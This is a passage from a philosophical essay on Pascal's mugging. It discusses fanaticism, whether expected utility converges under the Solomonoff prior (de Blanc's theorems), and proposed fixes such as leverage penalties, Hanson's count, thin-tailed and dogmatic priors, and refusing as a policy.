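This argument assumes that value is the total of the good in all lives, so that the thousandth life saved adds as much as the first. Someone who caps utility will deny that multiplying the numbers leaves the choice essentially the same. This reply is consistent, but it rejects a principle that most people apply without hesitation when the numbers are small.

It may also be hard to act on a timid view even if you think one is probably right. Suppose you are unsure which theory of value is correct. You treat this uncertainty as you would any other, by maximising expected utility, and you never go against a preference that all your candidate theories share. Beckstead and Thomas apply a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that your own utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

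u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

with every weight positive. If even one of the theories puts no upper limit on the value of the prizes, neither does the sum, and you become a fanatic on the strength of a theory you hardly believe. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that one could instead conclude that expected utility is the wrong way to handle uncertainty about value.

### The cost of accepting

Fanaticism conflicts with another plausible principle, that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. The St Petersburg gamble shows the conflict. It pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Every prize is finite, so the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes. The principle then implies that the gamble is better than itself,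 which is impossible.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't come from expected utility theory. If fanaticism is true, then for any prize x₀ there is a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a prize x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these prizes at those probabilities is better than every one of them. To keep the principle that no gamble is better than every prize it offers, a fanatic must deny something even harder to doubt, that an act which turns out at least as well as another in every case is at least as good.

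Infinite prizes cause further trouble. Given any sure finite good and any probability above zero, a fanatic prefers that probability of some larger finite prize. An infinite prize at the same probability is better still, so any chance of one outweighs every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants at the limits of technology, nearly certain, and right, that no infinite payoff is possible. They could build a utopia, but if they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on looking for an infinite payoff, and will continue as long as any doubt remains.

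Every option has serious drawbacks, none of which I find decisive. Even if we accept fanaticism, we need not pay the mugger, because the devil's tickets have stated probabilities and the argument doesn't establish how probable the mugger's story is. Someone who takes every trade could still refuse the mugger if the probability of his story falls as fast as his promises grow, which is what a leverage penalty is meant to ensure. Without some such penalty, the Solomonoff prior creates a worse problem than the devil's tickets, because every act then amounts to a St Petersburg gamble and we can't avoid it by declining to buy a ticket.

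### Why the sum has no limit

A program can search for a world without describing it in detail. Let it go through the computable worlds, calculate the utility of each, and produce the first one it finds with a utility above n². This requires a utility function that a program can calculate and that has no upper limit. The search routine takes some fixed number of bits, c, and the number n takes about log₂ n more. The weight of the program is therefore about

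2^-(c + log₂ n) = 2^-c / n

and its contribution to expected utility is at least

(2^-c / n) × n² = 2^-c × n

which grows without limit as n increases. If c is 1,000, the contribution passes 1 when n reaches 2^1,000 and keeps growing after that.

This calculation leaves out the extra bits needed to mark where n ends when a machine reads its program one bit at a time. We cannot skip these bits, because weights of 2^-c / n would add up to infinity over all n, while probabilities can add up to no more than 1.

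The sum still diverges when the extra bits are counted. One simple code marks the length of n by putting a row of zeros in front of it, one fewer than n has binary digits. This roughly doubles the number of bits needed for n, to at most 2 log₂ n + 1, so the program's weight is at least 2^-c / (2n²). Multiplied by a utility of n², this gives at least 2^-c / 2 for every n. The contributions no longer grow, but infinitely many of them are at least this large, so they have no finite sum.

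A more economical code uses the row of zeros only to announce the length of n's length. The end marker then takes only about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, and the contribution is roughly

2^-c × n / (log₂ n)²

Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 2,600 when n is 2^20 and about 690 million when n is 2^40. With a few more bits, the program can search for a utility above n↑↑↑n instead of n², and then no marker of this kind makes a noticeable difference.

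### Theories that also fit the record

The worlds that such a search finds may look nothing like ours, in which case your observations rule them out. Hänni's unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, describes a program that avoids this problem by storing every observation you have made so far in a table and playing it back. The program then computes f(m) = m↑↑↑m and simulates one long, happy human life that many times.

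The table makes the program enormous, but its size doesn't depend on m. If everything except m takes C bits, the program's weight is about 2^-C / m, and the total contribution of these programs is proportional to

2^-C × (sum of f(m) / m over all m)

which is infinite whatever C is.

In the million-bit example, a theory that stores the whole record needs 399,000 more bits than the law with its table of unexplained bits, so its prior weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^-120,111 (ignoring the rest of the program). The number of lives is 1 when m is 1, 4 when m is 2, and 3↑↑↑3 when m is 3, which is so large that the penalty no longer matters. Storing the whole record is about the most wasteful way to fit it. A look-alike theory that keeps the law needs only a few hundred extra bits.

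Hänni assumes that utility rises in proportion to the number of identical happy lives, and that the machine's scratch work is not part of the world it simulates. Both assumptions could be disputed. Hänni calls the second potentially weird but suggests that we could do without it. Hänni also leaves open whether a leverage penalty, which is a penalty on being in an influential position, would help. It might work only if moral worth required agency, since a theory could otherwise include any number of beings who matter but never act.

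### De Blanc's theorem

Both constructions use the fact that the Solomonoff weights fall fairly slowly. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves that making the weights fall faster does not avoid the problem if the prior has a computable floor. A computable floor is a rule for calculating, from a theory's program, a positive number no greater than the theory's probability. The Solomonoff prior has one, because you can find a program's length without running it. A prior that gave the nth program a weight proportional to only 1/(n↑↑↑n) would have one too.

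De Blanc treats the environment as an unknown function from actions to outcomes, both represented by whole numbers. You have tried a finite set of actions and are considering a new one, k. Your hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the outcomes so far. Your utility function is unbounded above, below, or both, and a program can compute an unbounded lower bound on its absolute value.

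The proof begins with a numbered list of all programs. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program up to number x gives for the input k, ignoring programs that never halt on k. No program can compute B, because no program can determine in general which programs will halt.

De Blanc then shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose it exceeded some computable function f only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. But the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own place in the list, so there is a program, number p, that outputs F(p) for every input. This program is among the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

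The next step turns large outputs into theories. Each program n defines a theory that repeats the known outcomes for the actions you have tried. For any other action, the theory runs program n on k and returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. If program n halts, the theory fits all your data and predicts an outcome at least that good or bad.

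Because we can write out each of these theories mechanically, we can also calculate the floor under its probability. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1/floor among the theories built from programs up to number x, rounded up. Then q is computable, so B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. Each time, one of the theories has a utility at least as large in size as the reciprocal of its probability, so

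probability × |utility| ≥ 1

A series converges only if its terms shrink towards zero. This one has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so the expected utility of k does not exist. Since k could be any untried action, no untried action has an expected utility.

### A failed counterexample

The forum post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* claimed to find a case in which the expected utility sum converges. The poster imagined possible worlds numbered by i. World i has a probability of 3/4^i and an outcome of at most 2^i, with utility equal to the outcome. The utilities have no upper limit, but world i contributes at most 3/2^i to the sum, so the total is at most 3.

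The arithmetic is correct. But several commenters pointed out that the poster was wrong to choose which worlds were possible, because de Blanc's hypotheses have to include every computable function that agrees with the observations. One commenter persuaded the poster by taking a world on the list, keeping its outcomes for the actions already tried, and changing the rest. The resulting function is computable and fits the data equally well, but it wasn't on the list.

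Another reply in the same thread makes a better criticism. It argues that people easily oversell the theorem, because it depends on an odd requirement that the floor give a number for every program, including those that never halt and so never amount to a theory. This requirement does limit the theorem. If we divided each theory's weight by the size of the utility it predicts, the resulting prior could have no computable floor, because we would have to know how large a program's output was before knowing whether it had one. The theorem would not apply, and the sum would converge. The Solomonoff prior meets the requirement, however, so the theorem still applies to it. The criticism indicates that a successful penalty has to depend on what a theory predicts, and not only on the length of its program.

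### An undefined answer is not a victory for the mugger

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and that judges outcomes by the whole sequence of its perceptions. If its utility function is unbounded above, in a way that a program can verify, then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If it is unbounded below as well, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

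This problem differs from the one Yudkowsky described. The mugger wins only if paying him has a higher expected utility than refusing. If neither act has an expected utility, expected utility theory recommends neither paying nor refusing. It also gives no guidance on whether to add another egg to the omelet. This happens even if no mugger approaches you, because the improbable theories that cause it are already in the sum.

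If we compare two acts by subtracting one from the other, theory by theory, instead of comparing their totals, the series of differences can also lack a sum. The subtraction removes the many theories that predict the same vast utility whatever you do, since their stakes are zero. But a small change to de Blanc's construction makes a theory deliver the vast utility only if you pay, or only if you refuse. The same proof then gives infinitely many differences of at least 1 in favour of each act, so the series doesn't converge.

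Another idea is to stop adding at some point, for instance by ignoring all programs longer than a million bits. That leaves finitely many theories, so the sum exists if each one gives your acts finite utilities. But the theories with the most extreme stakes will dominate the sum, which brings back the problem of fanaticism, and raising the limit by a few bits may change the recommended act. A commenter on the counterexample post offers a sensible rule of thumb that if something blows up at an infinite limit, it may also blow up at a point you could reach.

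De Blanc's 2009 paper ends with four ways to escape its result:

- *Let utility depend on more than perceptions.* De Blanc finds the assumption that it doesn't questionable, because it is like caring about your perception of your friends and not about your friends. Dropping it takes us outside the theorem but does not guarantee that the sum converges. Hänni's happy lives need not appear in anyone else's perceptions, and that sum still diverges.
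- *Use a utility function that no program can compute.* De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence equal to its description length, which he says is unbounded but has a finite expectation. That is true for the steep prior he uses as an illustration, where the ith program has a weight proportional to 2^-i. It is false for the Solomonoff prior. Take the 2^n sequences that consist of n arbitrary bits followed by endless zeros. Together they have a weight of at least about 1/(n(log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor, and most have a description length of about n or more. Each n therefore contributes at least about 1/(log₂ n)², and these contributions add up to infinity.
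- *Consider fewer hypotheses.* We would have to exclude theories that fit everything observed so far, such as one commenter's example that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. Few people would miss that theory, but excluding it in advance gives up what made the Solomonoff prior attractive.
- *Use a bounded utility function.* De Blanc suggests that this may be the simplest approach, because the sum is then certain to converge. Every act has an expected utility again, although if the bound is high enough, paying the mugger may still have the higher one.

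## The case that a theory's prior should fall as its stakes rise

A leverage penalty lowers a theory's prior in proportion to the number of people you could affect if it were true. The EA Forum's topic page *Pascal's Mugging* gives the rule of thumb that the chance of someone having the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n. Under this rule, a mugger who promises to affect ten times as many people makes his promise ten times less likely to be true, so the expected value of paying him doesn't rise.

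This penalty depends on what a theory predicts and not only on the length of its program, as it must to escape de Blanc's theorem. But anyone can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by lowering a probability, so the penalty needs a justification independent of Pascal's mugging.

### Why the rules of probability do not supply it

Some people have hoped to derive the penalty solely from the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Let P(N) be the probability that you can affect exactly N people. If P(N) were at least 1/N for every N beyond some point, the total would be infinite, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit even if you drop any finite number of terms from the front. So P(N) cannot stay at or above 1/N as N grows.

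If N is the size of the stakes, its probability has to be below 1/N for infinitely many N, but not for all of them. For example, a prior could give a probability of 2^-(k+1) to the kth number in the series 10^(10^1), 10^(10^2), 10^(10^3) and so on. These numbers would together use half of the total probability, and the other half could be spread over the remaining numbers. The hundredth number in the series is a googolplex, and its probability would be 2^-101, or about 4 × 10^-31. The Solomonoff prior is similar, because numbers with short programs, which are the ones a Pascal's mugger will name, get far more weight than their neighbours.

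A variant of the argument starts from the fact that the power to affect at least N people becomes less probable as N rises. But this probability can fall arbitrarily slowly. Even a prior below 1/N for every N would not guarantee that the expected number of people affected is finite. For example, weights proportional to 1/(N (log₂ N)²) have a finite sum, but multiplying each by N gives terms proportional to 1/(log₂ N)², which add up to infinity.

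In his original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a different penalty, on theories that take a lot of time or memory to compute. He called it a hack that solves the problem and asked whether it was true. It would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since computing a backdrop takes less memory than computing real galaxies. We have good evidence that the universe is large and takes a lot of computation, so a penalty on size alone is hard to believe.

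### Hanson's count

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason, based on your place in the universe rather than its size. Few people can each decide the fate of a great many others, because there are not enough others for everyone to have that power.

*Pascal’s Muggle* turns this into a bound. Call a person solely responsible for an event if it depends on the decisions of at most ten people, and suppose that at most ten such events settle any one person's fate. Then at most 100 people are solely responsible for the fate of any given person. In a population of M people, there are at most 100M pairs of a responsible person and an affected one. Someone who is responsible for X people takes up X of these pairs, so at most 100M/X people can be in that position. As a share of the population, that is

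(100M / X) / M = 100 / X

whatever M is. Before you know anything about who you are, the probability that you are responsible for the fate of X people should therefore be no more than 100/X. The tens are arbitrary, and changing them changes only the constant.

Yudkowsky adds that counting causal nodes, the separate events in a network of causes and effects, works as well as counting people, as long as the network is finite. If problems arise only for infinite networks, he suspects that infinity causes them.

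Under this penalty, a theory with a googolplex of inhabitants keeps its full weight, but it becomes improbable that you are one of the few inhabitants who decide what happens to the rest. Earlier we left open whether a short description such as "the person whom the mugger stops" could pick you out from a vast population and so give you more weight than the other inhabitants. Hanson's count rules this out, because it gives every inhabitant an equal share of the world's weight.

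### Complexity and leverage together

Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal keeps the Solomonoff prior's penalty for complexity and adds a penalty for leverage. Suppose that a theory takes K bits to describe and says that you can affect N people, and count each of their lives as one unit of utility. Its contribution to expected utility is then

2^-K × (1/N) × N = 2^-K

The number of people cancels. The weights 2^-K add up to at most 1, so the whole sum is at most 1, or at most 100 if we keep the constant from Hanson's count. The sum of the terms' absolute values is also finite, so the order in which we add the terms does not matter.

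The mugger promised to save a googolplex lives, and we took his story to be 10,020 bits long. Under the complexity penalty alone, his offer was worth 10^(10^100 − 3,016) lives. Adding the stakes penalty reduces this to about 10^-3,016 of a life. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because a prior that depends on the predicted stakes in this way has no computable lower bound.

The sum of the stakes converges, which is all we need to compare two acts. The total utility of the universe may still have no finite expectation, since theories with enormous populations that you cannot affect keep their full weight. But those theories add nothing to the difference in utility between the two acts.

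A leverage penalty without a complexity penalty would not work. In Yudkowsky's example, a mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars, and you give this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The expected gain is one life for five dollars, which is a good bargain, but you know of better ones. So you ask him to save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny instead, and he agrees. The probability of that is 500/3↑↑↑3, so you hand over the penny for an expected gain of one life. Under this rule, every wild promise is worth one expected life, however little evidence supports it. The offers also add up without limit, since a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people contributes one life, a 1/(3↑↑↑3 + 1) chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 + 1 people contributes another, and so on. With both penalties, the expected gain from the penny offer is 2^-K of a life, and the series converges because only a few of these numbers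 can have short descriptions.

One commenter on the essay called the combination a kludge, a patch over two theories that do not work together, and urged Yudkowsky to find out which of them was wrong. A related complaint is that a probability should reflect what the world is like, so we should not change it because a utility calculation went badly. Yudkowsky took this worry seriously and looked for a world in which the combined prior would give the true frequencies. He imagined a multiverse containing every mathematically possible reality. Each reality gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to 2^-K and divides it equally among its causal nodes. (He chose the silly name to mark a point that he considers himself deeply confused about.) As another commenter objected, nobody can test whether such a multiverse exists. But Yudkowsky only wanted to show that the two penalties do not contradict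 each other, and one possible state of affairs that fits both is enough to show that.

### The improbable position of early humans

A penalty of this kind could easily rule out believing that you matter. Yudkowsky tests it on a case where the stakes are large but not absurd. The galaxies we could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, and he loosely supposes that a successful civilisation could turn them into 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far. If we destroy ourselves, none of those centuries will happen, so these early humans are together responsible for all of them.

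We can reuse Hanson's formula with 10^11 responsible people in place of ten, keeping ten for the number of occasions that settle a fate. The prior probability of being in this position is

10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^-68

The prior probability that you are an early human is tiny, but about 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it, and Yudkowsky estimates that your visual system delivers about a million bits a second. You need experiences that are 10^68 times as probable if you are an early human as if you are someone else. If we take the world at face value, looking around the room gives you such experiences, because only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on a planet like this one.

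The same reasoning covers people who think they are unusually influential even for early humans. Suppose that 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. Narrowing 10^11 people down to 10^4 takes about 23 more bits, which is little compared with the 226 you needed to establish that you live on Earth. Someone who thinks it immodest to believe they are one of the 10,000 should find it far more immodest to believe they live on Earth.

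When the stakes are only 10^80, the leverage penalty gives you no reason to believe that our descendants run many simulations of early history. The penalty requires your experiences to be about as rare as your influence is great, and an early human's experiences can be that rare. You could still reject the face-value picture and suppose that our descendants run 10^20 simulations of every moment of early history. The chance that you are living through the original would then be much smaller, and your expected influence would shrink by the same factor.

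### The portal in the sky

The main objection starts from the fact that experiences can't be as rare as one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky imagines a man who applies the leverage penalty strictly and meets a mugger offering to save a googolplex lives. The man refuses to pay because the prior is about one over a googolplex. The mugger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes, and a gap opens in the sky while people in the next street scream. Through the gap, the man sees an image of the mugger at a console with a button that will save the googolplex people when the mugger presses it.

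The man still refuses. To believe that five dollars would save a googolplex people, he would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, far more than any human being could take in. So nothing the mugger shows him could convince him, though he is willing to believe that the mugger runs our world as a simulation. Yudkowsky calls him a Pascal's Muggle, after J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic.

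You might not mind being stubborn about magic, so Yudkowsky adds a case from physics. A few days later, a colleague at the man's research institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. Those people would never exist if we destroyed ourselves first, so if the equations are right, people alive today can affect a googolplex others. The man concludes for this reason that the equations must be wrong.

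The colleague asks whether the good and bad effects of her actions on that future might cancel out, down to the googolth decimal place. The man points out that only about a hundred billion people will ever have lived before that future begins, so her share of the influence could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing the stakes by ten trillion still leaves about 10^(10^100 − 13) lives, which is too small a reduction to matter.

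Hanson's version of the penalty does allow the man to accept the equations. But he can't accept that he is an early human in the universe they describe, because that universe would contain far more people who only seem to be early humans. This is hardly easier to accept, since a successful theory in physics would become a reason to doubt where he is.

### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky noticed later that the same penalty allows more sensible behaviour than this. Suppose that the mugger promises to save N people, where N is 3↑↑↑3, and that you begin with a probability of 1/N. You would have given less than one chance in a billion to seeing the sky split open today, and if the mugger's powers are real it is no great surprise. The likelihood ratio is then at least 10^9, so Bayes' rule raises the probability to 10^9/N. Multiplied by stakes of N lives, this gives

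(10^9 / N) × N = 10^9

A billion lives in expectation is worth five dollars, so you pay the mugger, although for every other purpose you remain certain that he is lying. If he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives, the result would have been the same, because it depends only on the strength of the evidence.

This theory's prior and posterior are both below one over a huge number, yet the theory determines your choice. A threshold on either probability would have excluded it.

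Yudkowsky's figures leave out the complexity penalty, which increases the evidence the mugger must provide. In the million-bit example, the look-alike theory needed 300 bits more than the ordinary law. With both penalties, the mugger's promise is worth 2^-300 of a life before the sky opens and 2^-270 afterwards, if the sky opening provides 30 bits of evidence. If five dollars spent elsewhere does a thousandth as much good as saving a life, paying the mugger is worthwhile only after about 290 bits of evidence. This threshold is high, but it is the same whether the mugger promises to save a thousand people or a googolplex.

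Yudkowsky himself found the reasoning suspiciously clever. He was nervous about the idea of someone handing over five dollars after seeing the sky tear open, while still claiming a probability of only 10^9/3↑↑↑3 that it did any good. In that position, he expected to conclude that his prior had been wrong.

In a 2017 reply, Alex Mennen proposed a way to check whether anyone really disbelieves the mugger this strongly. After the sky has opened, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth, some unlikely claim X is also true, such as that a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. A third person then offers you a bet on X at generous odds. If your probability for the mugger's story is 10^9/3↑↑↑3, his remark gives you no reason to bet, because the bet has no astronomical stakes to make up for the tiny probability. Mennen expects that you would be confused and cautious but would still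 think you had learned something about X. If so, your probability for the story is far higher than 10^9/3↑↑↑3.

This seems right as a description of what people believe, but it does not show that they ought to believe it. A defender of the penalty could reply that you should ignore the tip. Still, the argument does show that someone who assigns the story a probability that small must treat it as false in every ordinary decision, including those made while looking at the hole in the sky.

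### What the penalty has to count

Commenters have tried to construct cases where the stakes are enormous but the penalty does not apply. These cases help show what we have to count.

One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a Matrix Lord, the ruler of the simulation we live in, who runs a long series of simulated civilisations. In each one he approaches a few people and offers, for five dollars, to keep a dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. In this scenario, perhaps one person in a billion can affect a googolplex others, so being in that position does not seem nearly improbable enough to offset the stakes.

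The case breaks the assumption in Hanson's count that at most ten events settle a person's fate. Specks are so small that many people can each be responsible for a different one. But a civilisation can hold only so many specks. If people in each of the previous googolplex simulations refuse the offer, about a googolplex specks are due to arrive in the present one, which doesn't have enough eyes or time for them. Most of the promised effects therefore cannot be real. For the specks to fit, the Matrix Lord would have to make his offer to a far smaller share of people, which would make receiving it improbable again. We can repair the penalty by counting the total difference that people make to each life, because that total cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst possible lives.

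That repair works only if there is a limit to how large a life can be. A kidnapper could instead threaten to give you an immortality drug and tie you up in a spaceship for 3↑↑↑3 years. He affects only one person, so a penalty on the number of people doesn't help. Bostrom's mugger similarly promised days of happiness to Pascal alone. Yudkowsky's version with causal nodes can handle these cases, because a life of 3↑↑↑3 years contains at least that many events, and you would have to be at one of the very few that determine what the rest are like.

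Counting nodes does not help if the kidnapper threatens one victim with a single moment of pain of intensity 3↑↑↑3, because the stakes are as large as before. To keep the sum finite, we must also assume that no single node can be worth more than some fixed amount. This assumption is weaker than a limit on total utility, but it is still a claim about what has value, and Hanson's count does not support it.

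Bystanders pose another problem for the simple rule. Suppose twenty people in the street overhear the mugger's offer. None of them can affect the googolplex lives, so under the rule they may believe the mugger, but the person he is talking to may not. If one of them steps forward to interfere, he gains influence over those lives and must stop believing the mugger.

A commenter compares this with a lottery on a planet with an enormous population. Scaled down, the example has 10^100 people and one winner. A man comes to Catherine's door, says he is a lottery official and that she has won, and asks for her identity card. As a prank, one person in 10^12 dresses up as a lottery official today and steals somebody's card. There are 10^88 pranksters and one real official, so Catherine should keep her card unless the prize is worth at least 10^88 times as much as the card. Her neighbours, who have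 won nothing, should judge the man at her door the same way.

The commenter concluded that location carries no special penalty and that only ordinary counting applies. That is a good reason to reject the simple rule, but it fits Hanson's argument well. If one person in N has real influence and twenty others are watching, then only twenty people in N see such an event from nearby. A bystander should therefore start from a probability of about 20/N and disbelieve the mugger almost as firmly as the victim does.

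Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, raise a doubt about where the penalty function comes from. Their Pascal agrees to state, for each number x, the probability that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss:

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Pascal also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x. The offer is then worth only a few billionths of a day, and he keeps his wallet. The mugger calls over his boss and says she has assured him that, whenever he would offer x days, another 2^x people like him will silently promise x days each. The 2^x cancels the 1/2^x. The remaining terms climb towards one millionth of a day as x grows, and since they do not shrink towards zero, their sum is infinite. Pascal thinks this story is almost certainly false and divides everything by a thousand quadrillion, but the sum is still infinite.

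Pascal can fix this by replacing x with 2^x in his function. The mugger objects that the change is ad hoc, since Pascal accepted the first function until he saw where it led. The mugger can also keep claiming greater powers for his boss. Pascal has to admit that he has no independent reason for choosing any particular function. Hanson's count would give him one. If 2^x muggers each promise x days, the total offer is x × 2^x days. A penalty on the total stakes would have included the factor of 2^x from the start, but Pascal mistakenly applied the penalty to each mugger separately.

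### Whether larger worlds should count for more

Mennen also argued that the penalty is wrong even for an ideal reasoner. Suppose there are N copies of you, where N is 3↑↑↑3. A Matrix Lord approaches one copy and will kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. You choose one policy for all the copies to follow, rather than asking which copy you are. If the story is true, a policy of paying saves about N lives. This doesn't rely on any coincidence about your location, since the Matrix Lord was bound to approach some copy.

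A commenter replied that we must also consider a world with N copies of you and no Matrix Lords, in which impostors approach one copy in every 10^10. Paying costs five dollars each time. So we compare

(probability of the real mugging) × N lives

with

(probability of the impostors' world) × N × 10^-10 × five dollars

and N cancels. If five dollars is again worth a thousandth of a life, the policy of paying is better only if the real mugging is at least 10^-13 times as probable as the impostors' world, which allows it to be about 43 bits longer. A story that is 300 bits longer fails easily. The calculation gives much the same result as a leverage penalty without assuming one.

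In *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen accepts this reply but shows that it does not end the argument. Suppose a world has N² copies of you, and Matrix Lords approach N of them, each controlling the fates of N others. Paying saves N² lives there, which outweighs all the five-dollar losses in the smaller world of impostors. But there could also be a world with N² copies and only impostors, which favors refusing again. Then there could be N³ copies with N² real muggings, and so on. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. We can group the terms to get either answer, but the series has no sum.

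Yudkowsky's sum converges and Mennen's does not, and the difference comes from how they treat populations. Take a world with weight w and M inhabitants, in which a share of at most 100/X can affect X people each. If the world's weight is spread over its inhabitants, your expected stakes are at most

w × (100/X) × X = 100w

and these add up to a finite total over all worlds. If we count the effects of a policy on every inhabitant, the stakes are at most 100wM. M can grow far faster than w shrinks, so the total has no limit. Hanson's bound holds in both cases, but it makes the sum converge only in the first.

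The two treatments correspond to two rules for reasoning about your own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the population in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give each world weight in proportion to the number of people in it. Mennen argues that anyone who adds up utility across people should bet as the second rule recommends. Suppose that either one person or two people exist, with equal probability, and that everyone can risk two dollars to win one by betting that there are two. If everyone takes the bet, two people win a dollar each in the two-person world, and one person loses two dollars in the other. The expected total gain is zero, so these odds are fair, and accepting them as fair means betting as if the two-person world were twice as probable as the other.

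The same rule gives no answer about the mugger. It sets the probability that he is honest equal to the expected number of people whom honest muggers approach, divided by the expected number whom any mugger approaches. If both numbers are infinite, the ratio is undefined. Mennen therefore also rejects the conclusion that we should pay. He thinks this conclusion assumes that utility rises in proportion to the number of people, and that this assumption yields no coherent preferences.

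Mennen allows one exception, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's reality fluid. Suppose all experiences in the universe share a fixed total importance of 1, and you believe your share is about 10^-100. A mugger who claims power over minds with 3↑↑↑3 times your share can be right only if your share is no more than 1/3↑↑↑3. The possible gain is therefore at most 1, and you can refuse if you think it sufficiently improbable that your share is that small. This makes the sums converge. But Mennen doubts that such a quantity exists in nature, and if it does not, he sees no reason to care less about an experience because of where it happens.

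### Refusing as a policy

Zvi Mowshowitz, who also responded to Yudkowsky in 2017, calls the leverage penalty a crude hack. He would still refuse to pay the mugger in the alley, even though he puts the probability that the mugger is a Matrix Lord far above five in a googolplex. He would pay him once the sky opens.

His reason is that a choice of this kind is a choice of policy, and other people respond to policies. Muggers carry guns because we pay people who point guns at us, and they would carry bananas if we paid people who pointed those instead. Similarly, someone who pays for unsupported promises will attract more of them, and the promises will contain larger numbers, since a larger number is just as easy to say. By contrast, anyone who can open a portal in the sky has easier ways to get five dollars, so he has little to gain by lying, and paying him does not encourage ordinary fraudsters.

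This explains well why a large number should not impress us when the only evidence for it is someone's word, but it does not solve the problem of expected utility. A commenter replied that the losses from attracting fraudsters are all of ordinary size, so without a leverage penalty, even a tiny probability that the mugger is honest outweighs them. Mowshowitz answered that his policy also affects people in other worlds whose decisions resemble his. But he thought he could do without that answer, because before he sees any portal he has to regard genuine muggers as an extremely improbable source of benefit. This assumes a low probability again, which still needs a justification.

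### Thin tails and dogmatic priors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed basing the low probability on experience. Most actions are moderately good or bad, and very few are thousands of times better than the alternatives. So you might adopt a normal prior for an action's value, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Value here means how good the action is compared with others, all things considered, rather than how many lives it saves. An estimate of a vast benefit might be wrong because, for example, it exaggerates the chance of success or overlooks the good that the alternative would do.

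The tails of a normal distribution are extremely thin. The probability that an action's value exceeds 10 is about 8 × 10^-24, and the probability that it exceeds 40 is below 10^-349. Multiplying probabilities this small by the value makes almost no difference. Karnofsky also allows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. Its tail is thicker, but it also eventually falls faster than any fixed power of the value.

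Karnofsky's prior protects you from the mugger more thoroughly than a leverage penalty does, perhaps too thoroughly. If the probability falls exactly as 1/N, evidence of a given strength has the same effect on the choice whatever the size of the promise. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can win by naming a larger number. If it falls faster, as it does under Karnofsky's prior, a larger number makes the offer less attractive, and for a large enough promise even the portal will not persuade you to pay, so you are a Muggle in action as well as in belief.

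Experience of ordinary decisions also can't establish that the tail is thin, because it contains almost no information about extreme cases. Suppose you are 99.99 per cent confident in the bell curve and give the remaining 0.01 per cent to a distribution with a much thicker tail. For large enough values, nearly all the probability comes from the second distribution, and it is only 10,000 times smaller than it would be if you were certain of that distribution. The Solomonoff prior also has a tail that falls very slowly, and ordinary observations do not make it thinner.

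The alternative, which philosophers call dogmatic, is to assume the low probability from the start. (This is unrelated to Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, under which an agent expects to be punished for leaving a fixed course of action.) You lower a scenario's prior probability in proportion to how much you could affect in it, and give zero probability to scenarios in which you could affect an infinite amount. You can still have reason to vote, because ordinary evidence supports modest probabilities such as a chance of about one in N of improving the lives of N people.

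The obvious objection to lowering a theory's prior as its stakes rise is that this is motivated reasoning. We should work out what is true before deciding what to do, and the dogmatist seems to reject theories because he dislikes their consequences. Defenders answer that we already let practical needs shape our priors when we prefer simple theories. Suppose you start by treating every sequence of 100 coin tosses as equally likely. After 99 heads, the chance of heads on the last toss is still one half. To learn from the record, you have to assume in advance that some patterns are more probable than others, and you can't justify that assumption from experience without arguing in a circle. Defenders say we make it because we couldn't get by otherwise, and that a dogmatic prior is acceptable for the same reason.

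The comparison is fair, but usefulness is a weak guide for choosing a prior. One critic points out that we could learn almost as well with a prior that favored simple theories but made an exception for one complicated theory we liked. Also, if a prior gives zero probability to every scenario with infinite stakes, no evidence can correct it if one of them is real. Hanson's count gives the leverage penalty a better foundation, because the penalty then follows from how many people could occupy a position of great influence, whether or not anyone had ever thought of Pascal's mugger. Hanson agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to propose more scenarios that would undermine it.

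## The case for ignoring small probabilities or capping utility

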